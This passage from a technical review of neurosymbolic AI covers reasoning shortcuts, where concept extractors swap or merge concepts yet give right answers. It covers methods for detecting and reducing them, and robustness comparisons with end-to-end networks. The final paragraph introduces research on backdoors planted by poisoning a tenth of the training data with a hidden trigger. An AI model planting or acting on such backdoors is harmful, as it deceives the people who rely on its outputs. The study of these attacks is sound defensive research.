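A second test used rendered scenes with two objects. The system had to decide whether the objects had the same color, the same shape, both or neither. Each training task contained only two colors and two shapes, so the network could use the same color symbol for gray objects in one task and green objects in the next. This causes no errors until a gray object appears beside a green one. Accuracy was about 25% on new combinations of familiar objects.

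The same failure could be deadly on the road. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. Its extractor has learned to output `red_light` for both, so the car still stops whenever it should. A developer then reuses the extractor in an autonomous ambulance and adds a rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the ambulance may not stop for a pedestrian, because the extractor labels the pedestrian as a red light.

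### The labels that would settle the meaning

Output supervision avoids the need for concept labels, but those labels would also identify which concept is which. If the network can represent every map and nothing else guides the training, the answers determine the concepts only when each answer is compatible with a single combination of concepts. In the braking-car example, the output labels would have to distinguish an empty road, a red light alone, a car alone, and both together, which is the same information that concept labels provide.

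Digit addition seems to avoid this problem. A network can learn to recognize digits from their sums, even though the 100 pairs of digits have only 19 possible sums. The developer supplies the missing information by splitting the input into two images, sending both through the same network and including pairs such as 3 and 3. This takes far less work than labeling thousands of digits.

Driving scenes are harder to divide into separate objects. A traffic light, a pedestrian and a solid line can appear in one image, and processing them separately requires locating each one first. This takes either more labels or another trained model, which can make its own mistakes. The field's standard first example avoids this step, so it is unusually favorable to output supervision.

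### How much the defenses establish

Many rule sets do determine the concepts a network learns, but this guarantee depends on the whole setup, including the data and the network. In the continual-learning paper by Marconato and colleagues, DeepProbLog reached about 99% accuracy on the digits without any digit labels when it could train on all the digit-addition data at once. The experiment with 16 pairs used the same rule of addition, yet the digit scores were close to zero. A developer therefore has to establish the guarantee for each application and can't do so from the rules alone. Even when it holds, it applies only to networks with the best possible score, which real driving systems don't reach.

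A second defense is that a shortcut does no harm as long as the task stays the same. The survey accepts this for applications that need only accurate and rule-abiding answers. The swapped car will brake correctly for every red light and every car in front, on new roads too. But the car whose second detector never fires can fail under the same rules if it meets a kind of scene that was missing from training. The defense therefore holds only if "the same task" means the same rules and the same combinations of concepts, and a car on public roads may meet combinations that weren't in its training data.

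If only the final action matters, as the defense assumes, developers also lose much of the reason to use named concepts that a person can read. Explanations, safety shields and proofs about pedestrians all use the concepts themselves. When the car that outputs `red_light` for pedestrians correctly stops for one, its explanation will cite a red light that isn't there, and a passenger may well believe it.

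The third defense is that people can inspect named concepts, which an end-to-end network doesn't offer. This is a real advantage, since a single photograph of a red light on an empty road exposes the swap by activating `car_in_front`. But the inspector must know what is in the picture and choose one that reveals the error. The swapped extractor's output is correct when both hazards are present or neither is, so a sample of busy intersections could make it look reliable. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations, and an extractor may be wrong on only some of them.

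Inspection also needs some concept labels, though far fewer than training would. The low concept score on BDD-OIA was discovered only because annotators had already labeled all 21 concepts.

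## Detecting and removing reasoning shortcuts

A developer can start looking for shortcuts before training a network. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino turn this search into a constraint problem, so an existing solver can look for unintended readings of the concepts.

### Searching for a second reading

Suppose a network reads images of the digits 0 to 3, one image at a time. The training data contain only two kinds of pairs, a 0 with a 3 and a 1 with a 2, so the sum is always 3. Let $n_0$ be the network's reading of images that show a 0, $n_1$ its reading of images that show a 1, and so on. The training labels require

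$$n_0+n_3=3,\qquad n_1+n_2=3.$$

The intended solution for $(n_0, n_1, n_2, n_3)$ is (0, 1, 2, 3). If all four readings must differ, one pair must use 0 and 3 and the other 1 and 2. There are two ways to assign these values to the pairs, and each pair can take its values in either order, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 maps are possible, including the intended one. The other seven are shortcuts, such as (0, 2, 1, 3), which swaps 1 and 2.

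Two concept labels, one for images of a 0 and one for images of a 1, are enough to identify the right map. The first leaves only (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3), and the other rules out the second of these. Labels for 0 and 3 would leave both maps, because $n_0=0$ already implies $n_3=3$. A single label can't be enough, since it has only four possible values and there are eight maps to tell apart.

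Takemura and colleagues write that fixing $n_1=1$ reduces the eight maps to four. If each digit must have a different reading, fixing $n_1=1$ leaves two maps. If digits may share a reading, it does leave four, but there are 16 maps to begin with.

Their procedure first checks that the intended map satisfies the rules, then excludes it and runs the solver to find another. If the solver finds none, the rules determine the concepts. If it finds one, a repair step sets an output on which the two maps differ to its intended value, and the search starts again. Each repair removes at least one shortcut, so the process always ends. But a constraint such as $n_1=1$ is a concept label, so someone has to supply the kind of label that output supervision was meant to make unnecessary.

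Trying only pairwise swaps of concepts instead of using the solver can miss some shortcuts. Suppose each of three readings is 0, 1 or 2 and must be one more than the reading before it, with 0 following 2. The intended map is (0, 1, 2). Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy the rules because they shift all three values by the same amount.

In general, deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to check once found, but showing that none exists may require an enormous search. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like weighted model counting. Finding the smallest sufficient set of fixes from a given list is NP-hard.

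### Readings that coincide

The requirement that all readings differ makes a large difference on MNIST-Half, a common test for shortcuts. It uses the digits 0 to 4 in four kinds of pairs, which give these constraints:

$$n_0+n_0=0,\qquad n_0+n_1=1,\qquad n_2+n_3=5,\qquad n_2+n_4=6.$$

The first two equations settle 0 and 1. For the other digits, a choice of $n_2$ determines $n_3$ and $n_4$, and three choices keep every reading between 0 and 4:

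| Map | Readings all different? |
|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) | yes |
| (0, 1, 3, 2, 3) | no, 2 and 4 both become 3 |
| (0, 1, 4, 1, 2) | no, 1 and 3 both become 1 |

Takemura and colleagues can certify the task as free of shortcuts if the network must give different digits different readings. An ordinary network has no such constraint, so it can read both 2 and 4 as 3 and still get every training sum right. The certificate is therefore valid only if something else in the training keeps the concepts distinct.

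Takemura and colleagues report both counts for eight tasks from rsbench, a 2024 benchmark suite by Bortolotti and colleagues. Its tasks range from digit arithmetic to driving, and their concepts are known, so researchers can measure concepts and answers separately. The suite also includes countrss, a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts by approximate model counting. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, countrss assumes that the network processes each object separately, because the formulas would otherwise be far too large for current solvers.

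The last column of this table gives the number of fixes that the repair procedure added when readings were allowed to coincide.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts if readings may coincide | Shortcuts if all must differ | Fixes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Even and odd digit pairs | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of colored shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
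| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |

The second row is the earlier task with 16 training pairs. The reading for 0 determines the readings for the other four even digits, and six choices keep all of them between 0 and 9. The odd digits also have six choices, so there are 36 maps. One label in each group rules out the 35 wrong ones.

On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the repair had to fix every output. For BDD-OIA, the driving task, this means the rules did not reduce the number of labels needed. But the shortcut counts for these two tasks come from a few made-up samples, not the real training data. More data can only remove shortcuts, so a count of zero would also hold for the full dataset, but a large count might shrink.

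The check takes about half a second per task, but the developer has to know which combinations of concepts occur in the training data. For example, writing down $n_2+n_3=5$ requires knowing that the data contain a 2 next to a 3. In digit tasks, researchers know this because they chose the pairs. For dashcam frames labeled only with the driver's actions, someone has to look at a good number of frames to find out.

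### Concept labels and additional tasks

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, because training can then penalize a wrong concept even when the answer is right. How many labels a developer needs depends on the network. If it reads digits one at a time, a labeled 4 helps with every other 4. A network that processes a whole scene at once may learn the labeled combinations and still get the others wrong. In the worst case, according to the survey, a developer would have to label every combination of concepts. Vision-language models can produce labels cheaply, but they sometimes misidentify even basic concepts, and the network would learn their mistakes.

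A few labels after training are sometimes enough to remove a shortcut. If the braking car has learned `red_light` and `car_in_front` the wrong way round, a developer who notices can swap the two names. Renaming can't fix a network that classifies both 2 and 4 as 3, because it doesn't distinguish them.

A developer can add tasks, which give the network more answers to train on in place of concept labels. The horn rule helped in this way in the car example, but not every added task does. Suppose a network trains on the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the developer adds the question of whether the first digit is larger than the second. The table shows two readings of the digits that get both sums right.

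| Digit in the image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Comparisons correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | no, 3 and 2 become 1 and 4 |
| Reading B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | yes |

The new task rules out reading A but not reading B, so paying for its labels would not determine the digits. The solver can test a proposed task before anyone collects labels.

### Penalties that need no labels

Several methods are meant to keep concepts distinct without labels. One is the reconstruction penalty described earlier. Contrastive learning trains the network to assign the same concepts to slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images. An entropy penalty encourages the network to use all concept values about equally often across a batch of images.

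None of these penalties depends on the concepts' names, so swapping two names leaves all of them unchanged. At best they prevent the network from merging concepts, which is the condition that the solver's one-to-one count assumes. If they worked perfectly, they would remove every shortcut from MNIST-Half but leave one shortcut in the task with even and odd digits.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested two of these penalties on the even-odd task, with and without labels for every image of a 4 or a 9. The table gives the F1 score for the digits.

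| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The third row is surprising because DeepProbLog scored only 0.01 even though the intended map is the only one that fits the training data. A label for 4 determines all the even digits, and a label for 9 determines all the odd ones. The score is an average over ten digits, so the network can't have learned to recognize even the two digits for which it had labels. It used only three of the ten possible readings.

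Training therefore has to leave the correct map as the only optimum and also reach it. The solver's certificate doesn't cover the second requirement. The entropy penalty discourages a network from using only a few readings, which probably explains why it works so well with the labels for two of the three systems.

Reconstruction also requires a second network and makes training harder. It is feasible for digits on a plain background, but to reconstruct a pedestrian from a dashcam frame, a system would first have to separate the pedestrian from the street, which requires outlines or bounding boxes that the dataset may not have.

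### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own remedy needs labels, but very few of them. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers $z$, which one can think of as a point in space. The average of the points for the labeled examples of a concept $k$ is its *prototype* $m_k$. The closer an image is to a prototype, the more probable that concept:

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert z-m_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert z-m_j\rVert^2}}$$

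If an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for 2 and 3 from the prototype for 3, and is far from the rest, the network gives it a probability of 0.88 of being a 2. Training with the rules still produces corrections for unlabeled images, but these also depend on the distances. An image near the prototype for 2 is influenced mostly by that prototype, even if another label would satisfy the rules equally well.

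In an ordinary network, the labeled examples affect only their own share of the training. Only the rules guide training on the unlabeled images, and as the number of these images grows, the rules can lead the network into a shortcut. A network with prototypes uses the labeled examples in every prediction.

The next table gives DeepProbLog's F1 scores for the concepts. In the two tasks with one label per concept, the pretrained network also received more than 150 altered copies of the labeled images.

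| Task and labels | No concept labels | Pretrained on the labels | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd digits, one image per digit | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kandinsky patterns, one image per concept | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA, 126 fully labeled frames | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Labeling just ten digits raises the score from 0.04 to 0.96. On Kandinsky, most of the gain comes from having any labels at all, since pretraining does almost as well. Each concept also needs its own example. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia left one Kandinsky concept unlabeled, the score dropped to 0.65, and when they left two unlabeled, to 0.42.

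The driving score is poor in comparison, at only 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, even though the 126 frames have 21 labels each, or 2,646 in total. Other researchers have measured about 0.34 for DeepProbLog on this dataset with no concept labels, so the 0.08 baseline may be unusually weak, unless the two groups calculated their scores differently.

The difference may come from a condition in the theory behind prototypes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one label per concept can exclude as many shortcuts as labeling every example, if all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. Handwritten 3s probably meet this condition because they look alike, but dashcam frames with a pedestrian may not, since they may have little else in common and the pedestrian may occupy only a few pixels.

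### Rules as matrices

In July 2026, Takemura and Inoue proposed reducing shortcuts by changing how training uses the rules. They write the program as a matrix with one row per rule and a column for each fact and each negated fact. Multiplying the matrix by the network's outputs adds up how far each rule's conditions fall short of being true. If a rule has two conditions with values 0.9 and 0.8, the shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.2, so the rule's "if" part has a value of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A broken constraint raises the value of a special fact that should always be 0, and training corrects the outputs that caused the increase.

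They tested the method on MNIST-Half and then added more kinds of training pairs. The table shows the percentage of digits each system read correctly. NeurASP, an older system that combines a network with a logic solver, appears with two ways of writing the rules.

| Training pairs | Maps that fit | Matrix method | NeurASP, digit pairs listed | NeurASP, rule of addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the original four | 3 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 41.0 |
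| plus 0 + 2 | 1 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 41.1 |
| plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 1 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
| plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 1 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| plus all three | 1 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 |

With either shortcut on MNIST-Half, a network reads 0 and 1 correctly but gets 2, 3 and 4 wrong. Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the test images, so the scores in the first row match those expected from a network with a shortcut. Neither system avoided the shortcuts in the original task. Adding the pair 0 + 2 determines the correct reading of 2, and therefore of 3 and 4, but the matrix method needed two more pairs before it read nearly all the digits correctly.

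The rules in this experiment also contain more information than the rule of addition. As Takemura and Inoue print them, a training pair with the sum 5 violates a constraint unless the network classifies the images as a 2 and a 3, in that order. The rule of addition would also accept 3 and 2, or 1 and 4. Each sum in the original task therefore permits only one ordered pair of digits, which amounts to a concept label for both images. Taken literally, such rules leave no shortcut, so it is odd that the method scored only 41.1% with them.

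The weak results of the other systems are hard to interpret. DeepProbLog got 0.2% of the digits right in all five versions of the task, probably because it failed to learn the sums. A shortcut would have scored at least 41%, because any map that fits the original sums gets the zeros and ones right. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, also trained DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half. It got at least 90% of the sums and about 43% of the digits right, as one would expect from a shortcut. The 0.2% is therefore weak evidence that matrices resist shortcuts better than probabilistic logic does.

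### Flagging doubtful concepts

If the available rules and labels can't determine a concept, a system could at least flag that concept as uncertain. BEARS, a method for doing this, needs no concept labels and roughly preserves the accuracy of the answers, but it doesn't correct the concepts.

BEARS trains several concept extractors one after another. Each is trained to give correct answers while predicting different concepts from the earlier ones. The extractors can differ only on concepts that the answers don't determine, where they can learn different shortcuts. Averaging their outputs therefore shows which concepts are ambiguous.

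Suppose the braking car is at a red light on an empty road. One extractor correctly outputs "red light, no car", while another has swapped the concepts and outputs "no red light, car". Averaging the two gives each combination a probability of 0.5. The car still brakes with probability 1, because both combinations lead to `brake`, but `red_light` has a probability of only 0.5. If the developer adds a rule that sounds the horn at stopped cars, the horn also gets a probability of 0.5, which is a useful warning that the extractors disagree about whether a car is there.

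A single standard extractor can't express this, because DeepProbLog and Scallop normally treat the concepts as independent given the image. As in the earlier example, assigning each hazard a probability of 0.5 would lower the probability of `brake` to 0.75, so training pushes the extractor toward certainty.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, demonstrated the effect with pairs of images that each show a 0 or a 1. The label is the parity of the two digits, which stays the same if a network swaps 0 and 1. All 20 of their training runs learned to predict the labels. In 11 of them, the network had swapped the digits, and it was highly confident about them.

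They then trained a network that assigns a probability to each of the four combinations of digits, with a loss that spreads probability evenly over the combinations that fit the label. When the two digits differed, it assigned 0.5 each to (0, 1) and (1, 0), and it still predicted the labels correctly. It identified the digits no better than the other networks, but it was no longer overconfident about them.

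Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) doubt that the independence assumption does much harm in practice, arguing that earlier criticism relied on atypical settings. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that Faronius and Dos Martires used a problem without shortcuts, which couldn't have revealed the harm. They also concede that a programmer can model dependence in DeepProbLog or Scallop by adding more probabilistic facts, but benchmark programs usually omit such facts.

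BEARS avoids the limitation because an average of several independent extractors is not itself independent. Its authors measured the calibration error, which is roughly the gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right. These are the results for DeepProbLog's concepts:

| Test | Without BEARS | Ordinary ensemble | With BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, familiar pairs | 69% | 64% | 37% |
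| MNIST-Half, new pairs | 87% | 77% | 38% |
| BDD-OIA | 84% | 79% | 58% |

The ordinary ensemble also averages several networks and encourages them to differ, but without regard to the rules, and it helps much less. Even with BEARS, the error on driving scenes is 58%, far too large for the stated confidence to be trusted. The confidence of the final answers cannot serve as a warning, since its calibration error on familiar MNIST-Half pairs was only 2% without BEARS.

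Training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors, and the experiments used between five and ten. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) avoids training an ensemble by using a single network that fills in the concepts step by step. All concepts start out hidden. At each step, the network predicts the hidden concepts independently of each other, given those it has already revealed. For example, with two different digits that are each 0 or 1, it may begin with equal probabilities for the first digit. Once it has revealed a 1, it can predict a 0 for the second with certainty. The network can therefore represent dependencies between concepts, even though its predictions within each step are independent.

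Training this network requires sampling concepts that agree with the known answer. Such sampling is NP-hard in general, so large programs need approximations or a compiled circuit. According to the survey, the method matches or improves on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

A person can act on such a warning by labeling the objects it flags. In an experiment on Kandinsky patterns, DeepProbLog began with ten labeled red squares and then requested labels for the objects it was least certain about. With BEARS, it reached more than 90% concept accuracy after 50 requests. Without BEARS, its requests were no better than random ones, and accuracy leveled off at about 75%. BEARS reduces the number of concept labels needed, but some are still necessary.

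A developer can also run a simple test that needs no special method, which is to train the same system several times and compare the concepts it learns. If two runs give near-perfect answers but disagree about the concepts, the task doesn't determine the concepts. In the experiment with zeros and ones, the runs split 9 to 11, which would have made this obvious. Agreement proves less, because every run may have found the same shortcut.

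### When the system also learns the rules

All of these methods assume that somebody has written correct rules, but some systems learn the rules along with the concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines what can go wrong in these systems. It describes *joint reasoning shortcuts*, in which the concepts, the rules or both are wrong but the answers are still right.

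Suppose a system has to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its concepts are 0 for an even digit and 1 for an odd one. The training data include every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The system could then learn to subtract the second concept from the first:

| Pair | Correct answer | First minus second |
|---|---|---|
| even, even | 0 | 0 |
| odd, odd | 0 | 0 |
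| odd, even | 1 | 1 |
| even, odd (not in training) | 1 | −1 |

Every concept in this table is correct, so more concept labels would not reveal the error. The survey reports that joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and that concept labels and additional tasks help but are not enough to remove them all. Some joint shortcuts are harmless. For example, a system might use 0 for odd and 1 for even throughout, with rules that match, and a person can fix this by renaming the concepts. The subtraction rule is a real mistake, but a reviewer can find it by trying all four combinations because the rule is written down.

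## Measured comparisons with end-to-end networks

The most striking comparison comes from Scallop's maze game. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that their Scallop agent won 99.4% of its test games after 50 training games, while an end-to-end agent won 84.9% after 50,000.

The Scallop agent started with much more information than the end-to-end agent. Its nine rules already covered all the planning. It also received each screen already divided into 25 cells and used the same network for all of them, so every screen gave the network 25 small pictures to train on. The network only had to tell players, goals, enemies and empty cells apart. The end-to-end agent had to learn from whole screens and a reward of 1 or 0 that the picture is a grid, what the moves do and that enemies end the game. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this agent had no access to the game's rules and that building them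 into it would be hard.

The maze result shows that knowing the rules of a game helps a great deal, but not that an agent has to train through them. A developer who has the rules and the grid could instead label some cells by hand, train a small classifier and run a standard route search. The experiment didn't test that approach, since its only baseline was the end-to-end agent.

The ratio is even larger for Sudoku. *Position* (2026), which argues for symbolic solvers, notes that NeurASP needed 25 training examples where a purely neural system needed 216,000. Only NeurASP had the rules of Sudoku, so the two systems had different things to learn. The paper anticipates this objection and replies that making the problem easier is the whole point. That reply is fair when the rules are available, but writing them in ordinary code makes the problem easier in the same way.

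### One network, two ways to reason

Richards and colleagues removed part of this imbalance by using the same type of network to process the input in both systems, in each of six tasks. One system passed the result to further neural layers, which learned to produce the answer, and the other passed it to a Scallop program.

They measured accuracy and then attacked both systems. The attacker knows the whole system, including the rules, and searches for a small change to the input that makes the answer wrong. *Attack success* is the share of accuracy that the system loses:

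$$\text{attack success}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy}}$$

The table shows Scallop's results with $k=3$, the only setting that Richards and colleagues used in all six tasks.

| Task | Accuracy: neural | Accuracy: rules | Attack success: neural | Attack success: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 2 digits | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| Sum of 3 digits | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.181 | 0.066 |
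| Sum of 5 digits | 0.283 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.104 |
| Count the 3s and 4s in 5 images | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.314 | 0.090 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.772 | 0.713 | 0.972 | 0.943 |
| Leaf species | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.600 | 0.705 |
| Spoken words | 0.862 | 0.848 | 0.664 | 0.869 |
| Pathfinder (are two dots connected?) | 0.726 | 0.734 | 0.713 | 0.990 |

The gap between the two systems is largest on the sum of five digits, but it is weak evidence about robustness because the neural system had barely learned that task. Counting is a better test because both systems got about 98% of the unaltered images right. Under attack, the neural system got 67% right and the system with rules got 89%.

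The three rows of sums suggest that this advantage comes from the addition step. Suppose an attack ruins each digit independently with probability $q$, and a sum survives only if all its digits do. Attack success on $n$ digits is then $1-(1-q)^n$. For the system with rules, all three rows give a $q$ between 2.2% and 2.3%, so its losses are about what one would expect if the attacker could only harm the digit recognizer. For the neural system, $q$ rises from 4.1% with two digits to 6.4% with three, so the learned addition seems to add a weakness that gets easier to exploit as the sums get longer.

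Ordinary addition code after a digit classifier has no such weakness either, so this advantage comes from exact arithmetic in general. The figures also depend on how good the attack is. The attacker searched by following derivatives, and Scallop passes none through the proofs it drops, so an attack aimed directly at the digit network might do more damage. Unlike robustness verification, a failed attack proves nothing about changes the attacker didn't try.

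The rules helped less against ordinary damage such as fog, blur and rotation. On five-digit sums with these corruptions, the system with rules lost 48% of its accuracy, while the neural system, whose accuracy was already low, lost 58%.

Neural networks can also learn some rules from examples. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (2026) trained end-to-end networks on 150 datasets generated from simple logical policies, without showing them the policies. Median accuracy exceeded 98%, though some networks failed to learn.

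### Rules made of loose descriptions

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Richards and colleagues wrote rules that define each class by 11 concepts. In these rules, a cat is an animal and a mammal with retractable claws, and a deer differs from a horse only by its antlers. Accuracy was about six percentage points lower with the rules than without them, and under attack both systems classified only 2% to 4% of the photographs correctly.

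This is unsurprising given the list of concepts. Five of the 11 are true of only one class: feathers for birds, antlers for deer, retractable claws for cats, trailers for trucks and "is amphibian" for frogs. For a network given only a tiny photograph, "has retractable claws" is little more than another label for "cat". The rules are also wrong for some of the pictures. Some deer have no antlers, and the network can classify them correctly only if it wrongly predicts antlers.

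Leaves look more promising because botanists do identify them by margin, shape and texture. But even people find these features hard to see in a photograph. Stein and colleagues asked ten people whether Scallop had correctly described leaves that it had classified correctly but a prompted model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had not. They rejected its description of the margin 59% of the time, the shape 60% and the texture 47%, though on texture they agreed with each other hardly more often than chance would predict. Each feature had only 15 questions, all about leaves on which the two systems disagreed, so these percentages don't estimate Scallop's overall error rate. They do suggest that some of its correct answers rest on features that people don't see.

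In the speech task, the network predicts up to six phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and the rules turn them into one of 13 words. People pronounce words differently, so these rules are approximate too. Larger values of $k$ raised accuracy to 0.850 on leaves and 0.877 on speech, close to or slightly above the neural system's. But at every $k$ that Richards and colleagues tried, the systems with rules lost a larger share of their accuracy under attack. The main results don't include a measure of variation between runs, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

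### Calibration and training data

A system is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure calibration, Richards and colleagues grouped the predictions by confidence and calculated the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, with larger groups given more weight, and the *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap.

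Expected calibration error was lower where accuracy was higher. On sums of two digits, it was 0.012 for both systems. With five digits, it was 0.345 for the neural system and 0.030 with rules. On CIFAR-10, the neural system did better, with 0.127 compared with 0.164. The maximum calibration error was usually worse with rules, even where accuracy was equal. On sums of two digits, it was 0.647 with rules and 0.377 for the neural system. Richards and colleagues attribute this to Scallop's outputs, which don't always add up to 1 across the possible answers. The maximum also comes from the worst group of predictions, which may be very small when a system is right 98% of the time. Still, a logic program doesn't necessarily provide better confidence values for a supervisor that acts on a confidence threshold.

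Advocates often say that rules reduce the need for training data. The next table gives the systems' accuracy, in percent, after training on only part of the data. Scallop used $k=3$ for digits and photographs and $k=15$ for speech.

| Share of data | Sum of 3 digits: neural | rules | CIFAR-10: neural | rules | Speech: neural | rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.8 | 91.7 | 41.1 | 30.1 | 44.6 | 42.1 |
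| 10% | 27.9 | 94.5 | 50.1 | 41.5 | 57.9 | 55.8 |
| 25% | 93.1 | 96.4 | 58.8 | 51.6 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| 100% | 97.5 | 97.8 | 77.2 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |

With 5% of the data, the rule of addition gave an advantage of 74 percentage points over the end-to-end network, but with all of the data it gave almost none. The rules for CIFAR-10 never helped. Counting the 3s and 4s in three images also has an exact rule, but the gap on that task was only two points with 5% of the data.

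Richards and colleagues attribute the difference to class imbalance. Three random digits add up to 27 only one time in a thousand, because all three must be 9s, so a network that learns sums directly gets few examples of that answer. A network trained through the rule of addition can learn what a 9 looks like from any sum that contains one. Counting has only four possible answers for three images, and even the rarest, three hits, is eight times as common as a sum of 27.

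In speech recognition, the neural system was 6.5 percentage points more accurate for well-represented groups of speakers than for others. With rules, this gap fell to 2.6 points at $k=20$ but rose to 11.2 at $k=3$.

### Dots and dashes that meant nothing

Pathfinder images show two white dots and several dashed curves on a dark background, and the system has to decide whether a curve connects the dots. The Scallop program expresses this in three rules:

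```
path(X, Y) :- dash(X, Y).
path(X, Y) :- path(X, Z), dash(Z, Y).
connected  :- dot(X), dot(Y), path(X, Y), X \= Y.
```

In the version by Richards and colleagues, a network looks at an image of 32 × 32 pixels and outputs 1,024 probabilities for dots, one per pixel, and 1,984 for dashes, one for each pair of neighboring pixels. Training uses only the final answer. Accuracy was 0.734 with rules and 0.726 without, so on this measure a developer would have no reason to prefer either system. (Li and colleagues had reported a gain of about four points over a plain network on this task.)

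Richards and colleagues then drew the predicted dots and dashes on top of the images and found that these marks didn't follow the real curves at all. The network activated the same small set of symbols in the same place for every image and switched a single dot on or off to give its answer.

To see why the rules permit this, suppose the network always outputs a dot at *a* and a dash from *a* to *b*, sometimes outputs a dot at *b*, and never outputs anything else. The program then derives `connected` exactly when there is a dot at *b*. The network can therefore determine by itself whether a curve connects the real dots, and output a dot at *b* only if one does. The program does no useful reasoning, and the whole system works like an end-to-end network with a three-line program attached. Training doesn't discourage this, because the labels don't include the positions of dots or dashes.

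This is an extreme reasoning shortcut, and the system was also very fragile. An attack of only ten steps removed 99% of its accuracy, compared with 71% for the neural system. Richards and colleagues conclude that models with such shortcuts are more vulnerable to attack. However, they demonstrated a shortcut only in Pathfinder, and the leaf and speech systems were also more fragile with rules, so the evidence for a general link is weak.

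The case for inspecting named concepts is stronger. The faulty symbols were visible in a simple drawing, without concept labels, because anyone can see where the real dots are. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) names agreement in meaning between the neural and symbolic parts as one of the field's two major challenges, along with the cost of inference and learning.

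### What attackers can and cannot reach

The pattern in the digit sums has a theoretical explanation. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study systems in which a network predicts attributes such as color and shape, and a circuit computes the class from them. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If an attacker changes the image $x$ to $x'$, the class $y$ and the concepts $c_1,\dots,c_n$ satisfy

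$$d\bigl(P(y\mid x),P(y\mid x')\bigr)\;\le\; d\bigl(P(c\mid x),P(c\mid x')\bigr)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\bigl(P(c_i\mid x),P(c_i\mid x')\bigr).$$

The second inequality assumes that the concepts are independent given the image. The first means that the circuit can't amplify a change in the concepts. The same reasoning applies to exact inference with handwritten rules. In the braking car, if an attack lowers the probability of a red light from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves the car in front at 0.8, the probability of `brake` falls only from 0.92 to 0.86. Learned layers have no such limit, so they can turn a small change in their input into a large change in the answer.

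Rules can even correct errors if the concepts contain some redundancy. When any two classes differ in at least $m$ concepts, a system that picks the nearest valid class can tolerate up to $(m-1)/2$ wrong concepts, rounded down, much as an error-correcting code does. With this method, Chen and Zhao kept accuracy on sums of five digits above 80% under an attack that pushed the standard version below 40%. But they had restricted the dataset so that any two classes differed in all five digits. In ordinary addition, 3 + 4 and 3 + 5 differ in one digit and have different sums, so a wrong digit can't be corrected this way. On traffic signs, an attack on one attribute also damaged the others, and the advantage faded. The comparison systems in these experiments all used concepts as well, so the results don't show how an end-to-end network would have performed.

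*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) examines a different threat, in which an attacker tampers with a tenth of the training data to plant a *backdoor*. A system with a backdoor behaves normally until an image contains a hidden trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. The paper compares DeepProbLog with a neural system that uses the same image network. One task is to multiply a handwritten digit by a second number given as a clean symbol.

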